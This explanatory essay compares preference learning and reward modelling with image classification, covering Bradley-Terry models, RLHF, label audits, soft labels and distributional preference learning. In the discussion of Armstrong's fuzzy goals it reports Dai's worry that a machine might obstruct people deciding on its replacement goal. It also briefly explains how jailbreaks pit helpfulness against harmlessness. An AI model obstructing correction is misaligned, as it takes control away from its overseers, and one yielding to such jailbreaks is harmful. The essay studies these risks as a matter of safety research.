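# Where the image-classification analogy for preference learning breaks down

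## How learning preferences resembles learning to classify images

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, comparisons, ratings or behaviour. Image classification, a more settled part of the same field, assigns each photograph to one of several categories, such as "dog" or "cat". Nobody has written a workable definition of a dog in terms of pixels, or a complete definition of what people value. Engineers got around the lack of a definition for dogs by training a neural network on many labelled photographs, after which it could sort new ones. Some writers on AI safety think that values might be learned in the same way.

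Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued for this resemblance in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), starting with a bad dog detector. This network treats every dog photo in its training set as an isolated patch. It classifies anything almost identical to one of those photos as "dog" and everything else as "cat", so it would fail on the first new dog. Real networks do better because they learn a wider and more nebulous concept, of which the training photos are only examples. Armstrong then asked whether a network could do the same for "friendliness" by treating people's imperfect attempts to define it as examples and working out the concept behind them.

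Armstrong uses $U$ for what people really value and $W$ for their best attempt to write it down. Giving a machine $W$ as its goal is likely to cause problems, since $W$ is certainly oversimplified. He proposes giving it $V = W + \Delta$ instead, where $\Delta$ encodes the fact that $W$ is only one example that imperfect minds came up with. Obtaining a good $\Delta$ is the hard part, but he is optimistic because image classifiers already do something like it.

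### Training and testing a classifier

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates classification with a shopper at the market in Groningen who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). Each mango is then a point in a square, and the mangoes the shopper has already eaten are labelled good or not good. A classifier is a function $h$ that labels every point in the square, including points that match no mango the shopper has eaten. The simplest kind draws a straight line, called the decision boundary, and labels everything on one side good.

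Photographs work the same way, but with more numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values for each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The boundary between "dog" and "cat" is a surface in that space that nobody can picture or describe.

Training sets the boundary between categories. A neural network has many adjustable weights, and each setting of the weights gives a different classifier. For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every category, and a loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. If the label is "dog", the loss is about 0.11 when the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when it gave "dog" a probability of 0.1. An algorithm called stochastic gradient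 descent works through the examples in batches and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A low loss on the training photos is worth little by itself, as the isolated-patch detector would also have one. What engineers want is generalisation, right answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Statistical learning theory therefore separates the empirical error, the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, from the true risk:

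$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,h(X) \neq Y\,]$$

The true risk is the probability that the classifier $h$ gives the wrong label to a new example $X$, with correct label $Y$, drawn from the same source $\mathcal{D}$ as the training examples. Engineers can't calculate it because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, so they estimate it by counting errors on labelled examples kept out of training.

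The best-known test of this kind was the ImageNet challenge, in which every group trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and was scored on the same held-out test set. The score was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning entry's error was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, and that a trained human's is about 5%. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

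An image classifier can have enough capacity to memorize its training labels without learning a rule that works on new photos. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, first with the real labels and then with random ones. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training photos both times. On new photos, it scored 85.75% after training on the real labels and 9.78%, about what guessing would give, after training on the random ones. With the safeguards on, the real-label score rose to about 89%. When they randomized only some of the labels, accuracy on new photos fell steadily as the share of corrupted labels grew.

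So the same network, trained by the same method, can either memorise the labels or learn a usable concept, depending on whether the labels follow a pattern in the inputs. This supports Armstrong's picture, but for that picture to hold, human judgements of good and bad must contain a pattern that this sort of training can find.

The classical theory guarantees good generalisation only when the set of classifiers to choose from is small enough, and for modern networks that set is so large that the guarantees are uninformative. Newer explanations attribute good generalisation to the training method's bias towards "simple" solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity to success on new data. If they are right, confidence in dog classifiers rests mainly on a long record of successful tests, and a preference learner would need its own record to justify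 the same confidence.

### The same mathematics with preferences

A preference learner needs labels too, and the common way to get them is to show a person two things and ask which is better. The standard model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It gives every item a score $r$ and makes the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ depend on the difference between the two scores:

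$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, then $P(A \succ B) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%. The probability is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of two, and 95% with a gap of three. Because only the gap matters, scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of 105 and 104, and the scores have no natural zero.

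Fitting the model means finding scores that make the observed choices likely. For each comparison, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. When the scores differ by one point, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring item and 1.31 if they chose the other. If 73% of many judgments favour $A$, the loss is lowest when $A$ scores about one point higher.

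Statisticians will recognise this as logistic regression, one of the oldest classifiers there is. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through $\sigma$ to get the probability of a "yes". Now let the score of an item be a weighted sum of its features, $r(x) = w \cdot x$. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(w \cdot x_A - w \cdot x_B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)$$

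This is logistic regression with the difference between the two sets of features as its input and "the person chose $A$" as its label. *Ludometrics* (2018), a work on measuring luck in games, states the equivalence for the original case, in which items have no features and each has its own score. The input is then a row of numbers with $+1$ for the first player, $-1$ for the second and zeros for everyone else. The decision boundary is the set of pairs with a gap of zero, where the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either item.

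Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network changes nothing essential. The result is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score each outcome or response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that training one "reduces to training a classifier with a cross-entropy loss". They also argue that the Bradley-Terry formula is optional, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick out the better one, and an ordinary binary classifier can do that. In more than 12,000 experimental runs, they found that such classifiers were a workable and more flexible alternative.

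Their analysis also explains why generalisation matters so much in preference learning. A public chatbot leaderboard can use the Bradley-Terry model much as a sports league does, because each system is compared many times. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 systems, or over 26,000 per system on average. In a reward model's training data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, and the responses the model must score later appear in none. This is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the model has to learn which features make a response better and apply them to new responses, just as a dog classifier has to recognise dogs in photos it wasn't trained on.

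The formula relies on assumptions about annotators that photograph labels don't require. Sun and colleagues list them: every response has a definite true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks the response with the higher total, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal distribution gives Thurstone's model, which behaves similarly.

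### From scores to behaviour

The label "dog" is the end product of a dog classifier, whereas engineers usually use a reward model to train a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions or responses. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given prompt.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Engineers first trained a language model to answer questions, using about 10,000 examples. Human labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. The reward model trained on these pairs was a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy,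 generated responses to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The objective in that last stage has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,r\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy as it stood before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers need the penalty because, as Lambert puts it, the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective". Training an ordinary image classifier involves no equivalent penalty, since ordinarily nobody is searching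 for the photograph that the classifier would rate as the most dog-like.

### The baby, the vases and the unknown objects

To train a chatbot, people judge thousands of examples. Armstrong's illustration is much smaller and concerns what a machine should do about things nobody has judged.

A robot moves through a grid towards a square with a flag, and loses one point for every turn it is not there. With no other instruction, it takes the shortest route, which leads over a baby. The designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over babies. The robot now goes round the baby but smashes some vases, because there is no penalty for that. This is the "closest unblocked strategy" of Armstrong's title. The robot has learned an isolated patch, so it does nearly what it would have done anyway and avoids only the exact thing the designers ruled out.

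Armstrong would rather have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things it should not crush. So he puts it in front of six types of object whose value it doesn't know. From some hand-labelled examples it has learned that people typically care about one object in six, and that an object they care about matters a tenth as much as a baby, which makes the penalty 10 points. The best route then takes nine turns' worth of penalties and runs over two unknown objects, for an expected score of

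$$-9 - 10 \times \tfrac{2}{6} \approx -12.33$$

The robot loses an average of 10/6, or about 1.67, points when it crushes an unknown object, and one point for each turn it takes. It will therefore take one extra turn to avoid crushing an object, but not two. This caution comes entirely from what the robot knows about objects in general, since no one has told it anything about these particular ones.

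That works if people supply the right rate, and Armstrong thinks they usually won't. People are better at recognising mistakes in hindsight ("you shouldn't have crushed the vase") than at listing in advance everything they would mind losing. In his example, people value one object in three but recognise this only in hindsight. They first tell the robot one in twelve, then revise this to one in nine after it crushes too many things. After repeated reminders that they keep guessing too low, they settle on one in six, which is still half the true rate.

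The effect on the robot's behavior would be large. At a rate of one in twelve, the average penalty for an unknown object is 0.83 points, less than the penalty for one extra turn, so the robot would never take an extra turn to avoid one. At one in nine, the average penalty is 1.11 points, just enough to justify one extra turn. At the true rate of one in three, it is 3.33 points, which justifies a three-turn detour. The route that seemed to lose 12.33 points actually loses 15.67.

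But the robot has a record of the first estimate, the corrections, the further corrections meant to allow for earlier ones, and the complaints that continued anyway. From this it can conclude that people underestimate, and by how much, and move straight to one in three. In Armstrong's example, it then picks a route that puts only one unknown object at risk. If the evidence supported a higher figure, it would take the longest and safest path. Armstrong compares this to the remedy for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect projects to finish sooner than they do. The remedy is to look at how long similar projects took and pay less attention to the details of one's own plan.

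Armstrong doesn't say how the robot should calculate the new rate. The simplest method would be to count how often people object. If they object to the loss of one crushed object in three, the estimate is one in three, whatever rate they gave in advance. This treats the complaints as correct labels and the stated estimates as noisy ones, which seems reasonable for vases.

The example has only one unknown quantity, and Armstrong admits that real preferences have many. People may care about an object only when it is one of a pair, or may not mind losing one if another of the same type is left. A robot that models only the overall rate would miss this. Wei Dai, replying to Armstrong, raised a harder problem. If people are wrongly certain that some kind of thing has no value, and build that certainty into the robot, the robot can never discover the mistake, because a probability of zero stays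 at zero however much evidence arrives. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was more an aspiration than a design, and that his main point was that the problem can be beaten in some circumstances, which the grid world does show.

### How strong the analogy is

The best argument for treating preference learning like image classification comes from the history of computer vision. For decades, researchers designed the features that computers looked for in images. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* lists edges, "generalized cylinders" and SIFT features as examples. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the challenge's 2010 winner still used SIFT and another hand-designed feature. In 2012, only one entry, AlexNet, used deep learning, in which the network learns its own features. It beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points, according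 to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and by 2014 nearly every entrant had switched to deep learning.

Charlie Steiner, who also writes on value learning, has carried this history over to preferences. Most plans for teaching values to machines, he argues, are lists of parts that people designed and can understand: a component that extracts small preferences, another that ranks them, a rule for adding them up. They look like computer vision before 2012. It may be better to leave more of the detail to large models and plenty of computing power, even if nobody can then read the steps inside. Armstrong's view of concepts points the same way. He expects a machine to draw boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable worlds that people don't know and couldn't state, as networks already do between cats and dogs. (Some of the vagueness in those boundaries he calls fuzziness,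 because even complete knowledge would not remove it.)

Image classification is arguably already a form of preference learning. No law of nature sets the boundary between "dog" and "wolf", so the labels record how people like to sort pictures, and networks have learned to sort them the same way. One objection is that the labels record how people actually sort pictures, which is a fact about their behaviour, and that a machine that perfectly copied human behaviour on moral questions would also copy the mistakes. The difference between what people prefer and what they do hardly matters for classifying dogs but may matter a good deal for learning values, and much of the disagreement about the analogy is over how much it matters.

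Results so far support the optimists, at least for chatbots. Reward models trained on a limited number of comparisons have guided the training of widely used systems since ChatGPT. Lambert reports that the method generalises across domains far better than training on example answers alone, although it is now only one of several training stages. Engineers also test reward models as they test classifiers, on benchmarks where they already know which of two responses is better. These successes are good evidence that the mathematics works, but they concern the tone, helpfulness and safety of replies, most of which resemble ones that people have judged. They provide much less evidence about how a machine would handle choices unlike any that people have ever considered.

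Steiner is sympathetic to learned features, but he is concerned that a model trained purely to predict people would tend towards whatever level of description predicts best, which might be closer to biology than to anything a person would recognise as a value. Computer vision avoided this problem because the labels named the categories that engineers wanted. The success of learned features over designed ones therefore shows how to find a pattern once labels identify it, but leaves open whether human choices identify values in the way that the word "dog" identifies dogs.

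### Six assumptions behind the classifier's success

When applied to photographs of dogs, the formula for true risk relies on six assumptions about the world. These include the assumption that old and new examples come independently from the same source, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

1. An agreed labeller exists, some person, group or procedure whose answer counts as the correct $Y$.
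2. Anyone can read the labels directly, since an annotator who writes "dog" means that the picture shows a dog.
3. The labels are stable, and a photograph of a dog will still be a photograph of a dog next year.
4. The learner has no effect on the labels: training a network changes neither the dogs nor anyone's opinion about which animals are dogs.
5. Test inputs are like the training inputs, because both come from $\mathcal{D}$.
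6. Engineers know what errors cost, whether every mistake counts the same, as in the formula, or some count more by a stated amount.

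## When the people who supply the labels disagree

The formula for true risk counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the correct label $Y$, so somebody has to decide what $Y$ is. Even in the best-known image datasets, the labels came from procedures with several arbitrary steps, and researchers who later checked them found many that were debatable.

### How a photograph gets its label

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's makers searched the internet for images of a given class and then asked annotators whether each image contained it. The annotators only had to validate a suggested label, not classify the image themselves, a difference that *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) also stresses. Someone who sees a feathery object and the single suggestion "quill" may well say yes, but would have said no if "feather boa" had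 also been an option. Many of the photos also show several equally prominent objects, although ImageNet allows only one label per image. A few classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook", and people can't tell their images apart.

Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use for testing. They kept the original label wherever a group of image models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five annotators judged each set of up to eight candidate labels, answering "yes" only if they were 95% sure that a label applied. A statistical method then estimated how error-prone each annotator was and combined their answers accordingly. For animals, the team counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote, because it drew indirectly on expert websites. They checked the procedure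 against 256 images labelled by five computer-vision experts, whose own disagreements they settled by majority vote. The team discarded the 3,163 images that ended up with no label.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited the test sets of ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five crowd workers judged each flagged example (or a sample, for the two largest datasets). A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this rule, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet.

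Only half of the 2,916 ImageNet errors had an obvious correction. For 1,428 of them, a majority of workers chose the same alternative label. For 597, a majority thought that both labels applied, and for 293, that neither did. For the remaining 598, no majority agreed on an answer.

The newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), found an even higher error rate in ImageNet, with about 12% of the original validation labels incorrect. It also found that a third of the images need more than one label and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The team trained seven annotators themselves and expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but the annotators kept running into questions that the guidelines didn't answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team added tags for imitations and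 reflections and rewrote class definitions as they went. At first they wanted to label every visible object, but then the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they settled for the objects that a person notices straight away.

Image labels also rest on convention and votes, so the contrast with values is partly one of degree. People tolerate the conventions for images because little depends on them. If a research team decides to label a toy gun as a gun and add a tag to mark the difference, hardly anyone will mind. Many more people would object to a team's decision about whether a chatbot should help someone plan an assisted death.

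The audits also show that models can learn the habits of the labelling procedure. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are valid labels too. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which of several right answers the procedure tended to produce. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect with wrong answers. On mislabelled images, larger networks agreed with the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often. A preference learner that does very well on held-out human judgements may likewise be matching the habits of the procedure that collected them.

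### Slips, ambiguous cases and differences in values

Suppose 70% of annotators give one answer and 30% give another. The 30% may have made a mistake, the case may be ambiguous, or the two groups may want different things. All three causes can produce the same split, but they need different remedies.

Labellers sometimes disagree because some of them missed the right answer. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time, so adding labellers helps. It doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. Volkov and colleagues used reverse image search to trace an ImageNet photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They relabelled the snake a sidewinder, a species that non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. More non-experts would only have confirmed the wrong label. Volkov and colleagues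 point out that majority voting reduces random errors but not shared biases, and they cite earlier work in which one expert label beat the average of ten crowd labels on fine-grained categories.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) present CIFAR-10H, a dataset for studying ambiguous cases. They asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos mentioned earlier, into its ten categories, and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each image. They chose these photos partly for their low resolution (32 pixels across), because people rarely disagree about sharp photos of clearly different things. If an image splits opinion 70 to 30, asking another thousand people would just measure the split more precisely, whereas a better photograph would often remove it.

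That doesn't work for every ambiguous case, because sometimes the category itself is vague. A sharper photograph of a toy gun doesn't settle whether it counts as a gun. One of the datasets that Northcutt and colleagues audited consists of film reviews from IMDB, labelled positive or negative. In 76% of the errors they found there, the five workers reached no majority, compared with about a fifth for ImageNet. Every word of a film review is already legible, so there is no equivalent of a sharper photograph, and a mixed review can reasonably be read either way.

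When people disagree because their values differ, adding labellers again only improves the estimate of the split. Better information may help a little, since two people who disagree about a new road may expect different amounts of traffic, and a good forecast could lead them to agree. But if they accept the same forecast and still disagree because one cares more about quiet and the other about getting to work, there is no mistake to correct.

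Asking the same person again can help tell these cases apart. Someone who made a mistake will often give a different answer the second time, and someone looking at a blurred photo may too. Someone with a firm preference will usually repeat it, though preferences also change over time. This method only works if the dataset records who gave each answer, and preference datasets are often pooled anonymously before training.

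### What more knowledge would not settle

Armstrong distinguishes uncertainty, which more information could remove, from fuzziness, which it could not. This distinction does not match the divisions between these cases. He explains it in a follow-up post, *uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, with an example about a single person.

In a thought experiment, a person has never considered population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares futures containing different numbers of people. A machine runs a hundred reasonable simulations in which someone introduces the person to the subject, in a slightly different way each time. The person endorses total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, in 45 of them. They choose average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people, in 15, and a compromise in the other 40. Even if we stipulate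 that there is nothing more to learn about the person's potential opinions on the subject, there is no single answer to what they "really" think.

Somebody has to decide how to use the result. The machine could adopt total utilitarianism, the most frequent answer. It could put the three theories on a common scale and combine them with weights of 45, 15 and 40, or with equal weights. Or it could use a smooth minimum, which makes an outcome's score depend mostly on whichever theory rates it lowest. Armstrong considers all of these valid.

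A reader of the post gave the example of a photograph whose pixels could have come from many different scenes, perhaps 70% of them containing a cat and 30% a dog. Studying the picture can't settle which animal was there, but asking the photographer could, so under Armstrong's definition this is still uncertainty. The reader also gave the example of a bioengineered cross between a cat and a dog, which would be fuzzy even to someone who could examine the animal itself.

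A machine with a fuzzy goal hedges, much as an uncertain one does, but it keeps hedging however much it learns. The robot in Armstrong's grid world can find out whether people value vases and then stop hedging about them, but no observation will turn 45, 15 and 40 into a single theory. Armstrong wanted the fuzziness to be permanent. Wei Dai had pointed him to an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, that a machine's uncertainty about human values would not be enough to make it accept correction. Armstrong took the difficulty to be that nothing restrains the machine once it has resolved its uncertainty.

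Dai saw a drawback in that. In the comments on Armstrong's original post, he asked whether the machine would be stuck with its fuzzy goal forever. If so, it would keep spending resources on values that people might have had but don't, and over the long run this could waste an astronomical amount. To avoid the waste, people would have to shut the machine down or change its goal before it had used up too much. But then the machine's safety would come mostly from people's ability to correct it, and rather little from the fuzziness of its goal. Dai added that the machine might even obstruct people trying to make up their minds, because once they had, they would want to replace its goal.

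Armstrong agreed that the fuzziness would never be fully resolved, but defended accepting it as a fallback. Researchers would first work out people's actual values as far as they could. If some fuzziness remained, they could take a known loss to avoid the likely disaster of maximising one sharply defined guess. He also thought the loss would be smaller than Dai feared, because human values have diminishing returns to resources. If 45% of resources go to what people really value, they get 45% of the possible value when value is proportional to resources, but about 67% when it grows with the square root of resources.

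Dai and Armstrong disagree partly about whether there are true values to find. Dai's objection assumes that people have real values, which a fuzzy goal would dilute. In the case of the hundred simulations, Armstrong denies that any fact makes one theory the real one. If he is right, there is no true goal against which to measure the waste. His reply is fairly persuasive on that point but weaker on Dai's worry about obstruction, which doesn't depend on how fast returns diminish. Armstrong had already conceded that his proposal was not a design for a correctable machine but something closer to a design for a low-impact one. A fuzzy goal looks reasonable as a way to limit damage while people can still change it, but much less reasonable as a permanent arrangement.

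### Training on everyone's answers

Another reader of Armstrong's post, John Maxwell, suggested borrowing a method from image classification. He would give the system a dataset of human preferences with soft labels, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, instead of writing down a best guess at human values. Armstrong thought this could work, but was most worried about the effect people's errors would have in unfamiliar situations.

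An ordinary, or hard, label gives the winning category a 1 and every other category a 0. A soft label records the share of people who chose each one. If 70% of people say that a blurred animal is a deer and 30% say that it is a horse, the soft label is 0.7 for deer and 0.3 for horse. When the network gives "deer" a probability of $p$ and "horse" the rest, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$-0.7 \ln p \;-\; 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

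This loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. With the hard label "deer", the loss would be just $-\ln p$, and training would push the network towards complete confidence in an answer that three people in ten reject.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the CIFAR-10H images, once with hard labels and once with soft ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photos, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder test that used less typical animals, such as gazelles for deer and zebras for horses. The networks' probabilities improved much more than their accuracy. Average cross-entropy fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary photos and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the harder ones. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.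 They were also more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it.

The disagreement over a particular photo contains information about that photo, so the benefit of soft labels comes from more than telling the networks that cats resemble dogs. To test this, the researchers took networks already trained on CIFAR-10, trained them a little further in different ways, and measured how well they predicted people's answers to new photos. For a network design called VGG, the cross-entropy was 0.54 after extra training on hard labels, 0.42 when every photo in a category had the same averaged soft label, and 0.34 when each photo had its own.

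In a variant of the experiment that bears on preferences, the researchers replaced the full distribution with hard labels drawn at random from it, so a photo with a 70–30 split in favor of "deer" would be labeled "deer" about 70% of the time. VGG's cross-entropy was 0.35, practically the same as with the full distribution, so a network learns about as much from individual votes as from the tally.

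In *To See Like a Human*, an article by Beck (2021) about this research, Peterson says that a perfect model "should be confused, because the world is confusing, intrinsically." That seems right for blurred photos. The 51 people who looked at the deer were in much the same position, and any of them might have said "horse". But when people disagree because their values differ, each person may be clear about what they want, and the uncertainty appears only when their answers are averaged.

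### A ranking that nobody holds

Reward models usually learn from individual votes too. For a single pair, ordinary preference learning already does what soft labels do, since a 73% majority for $A$ over $B$ becomes a reward gap of about one point. But the gap is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards $A$ and sometimes picks $B$, or 73% firmly want $A$ and 27% firmly want $B$.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or a random lapse of judgement. They found that a reward model trained on comparisons that depend on hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by its average probability of beating the others.

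This happens because, at the minimum of the loss function, an option's predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, has to equal its observed win rate. Otherwise, moving its score up or down would reduce the loss. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the options with the highest scores must be the ones that won most often. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model free to give every option any score (plus a small penalty that keeps the scores finite). Real reward models have to estimate most scores from features, so for them the theorem describes only a tendency.

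In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job, and it could give a blunt, balanced or encouraging reply. Group 1, with 60% of the annotators, ranks the replies from best to worst as blunt, balanced, encouraging. Group 2, with the other 40%, ranks them balanced, encouraging, blunt. Every annotator answers every comparison honestly and without mistakes.

The balanced reply wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of those with the encouraging one, an average of 70%. The blunt reply averages 60% and the encouraging one 20%. The reward model therefore ranks them balanced, blunt, encouraging, which is neither group's order. Fitting the Bradley-Terry scores puts the balanced reply about 0.31 points above the blunt one, and the blunt one about 1.24 above the encouraging one. The model's predictions then miss on every pair:

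| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt or balanced | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt or encouraging | 60% | 78% |
| Balanced or encouraging | 100% | 82% |

More data would not help, because the model cannot represent two groups with different rankings. Many people would call the balanced reply a fair compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice, but it wins only because the encouraging reply was among the options. Without that option, the blunt reply would have beaten the balanced one by 60% to 40%. Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can therefore change which of the others a reward model ranks first. In image classification, the correct label for a photo of a dog doesn't depend on which other photos are in the dataset.

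Pooling also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose group 1 works out how the labels are pooled and claims to prefer the encouraging reply to the balanced one. The balanced reply's average drops to 40%, the encouraging reply's rises to 50%, and the blunt reply, group 1's real favourite, wins with 60%. People who label images of deer and horses seldom have a stake in the outcome, so they have less reason to lie.

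Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money.

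Suppose the information leaves each high-income student 1 point worse off and each low-income student 20 points better off. The average effect is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = +3.2$ points. But four votes in five go against the information, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it about 1.39 below the alternative. If students could report their benefits as numbers, ordinary regression would recover the average of +3.2. That requires one student's points to be worth the same as another's, which is a substantial assumption.

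### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles soft labels. In distributional preference learning, the model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The range is narrow when everyone likes a response about equally and wide when some people love it and others hate it. When the range is wide, the designers know that something missing from the data is affecting the answers. The method also measures how much of the variation in scores the observed features explain, and a low value is a sign of hidden context.

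The distributional model was tested on a dataset made by Anthropic, an AI company. In one part of the dataset, annotators had preferred responses that were helpful and honest, and in the other, responses that did not go along with harmful requests. When an ordinary reward model is trained on both parts, its data doesn't include which instruction applied to which comparison. The distributional model identified this hidden context without being told, and gave wide ranges of scores where the two aims conflicted.

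This helped against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering requests it should refuse. Many work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so the resulting answer scores well by one standard and badly by the other, which an average can hide. When the researchers made the scoring risk-averse, by marking down responses with a wide range of scores, the model preferred jailbroken answers much less often.

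The experiment is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict, but it tested an unusually clean one, between two instructions that the dataset's makers had chosen. Random lapses, ambiguous questions and real differences in values all count as hidden context, and any of them can widen the range, so someone would still have to find out which was responsible, perhaps by asking the same annotators again.

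Marking down disputed responses is also a choice about values. It works for jailbreaks because almost everyone agrees, on reflection, that the chatbot should refuse. But it could make the admissions chatbot worse. Students disagree about the Pell Grant information, and if they disagree less about the other content, a risk-averse score would rank that information even lower.

### Whose answers to count

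Soft labels preserve the split in opinion among labelers, and distributional preference learning identifies the responses they disagree about. With either method, the designers must still decide whom to ask and how much weight to give each person.

Makers of image datasets face these decisions too, and handle them reasonably. Peterson and colleagues showed participants an obvious picture after every 20 trials and removed the 14 who got too many wrong. Nobody would call that unfair to people who see the world differently. A similar check for a dataset of moral judgements would need questions whose answers are obvious to everyone, and whoever chose them would be deciding which moral views disqualify a participant.

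The statistical method that Beyer and colleagues used has the same problem. It estimates each annotator's error rate from how well their answers fit with everyone else's, and gives less weight to those with high error rates. This makes sense for photographs, because an annotator who keeps disagreeing with the rest is probably careless. On questions of value, though, it would treat a consistent minority as unreliable. If the low-income students kept asking for information about grants, the method would reduce their influence below the one vote in five they started with.

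The choice of annotators matters even for photographs. All seven of Volkov and colleagues' annotators had a European background, and the team warns that they may have missed nuances in categories such as "abaya", a robe that many Muslim women wear. Someone who knows the garment could correct them. The snake was even easier to label correctly, because its identity depended on where the photographer was, which anyone could check. With values, people disagree about who the experts are as well as about the answers, so they can't settle a dispute by asking an expert. The designers have to choose the people and the voting rule before training starts, and they can't tell from the labels they then collect whether they chose well.

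## Why a choice says less about values than a label says about an image

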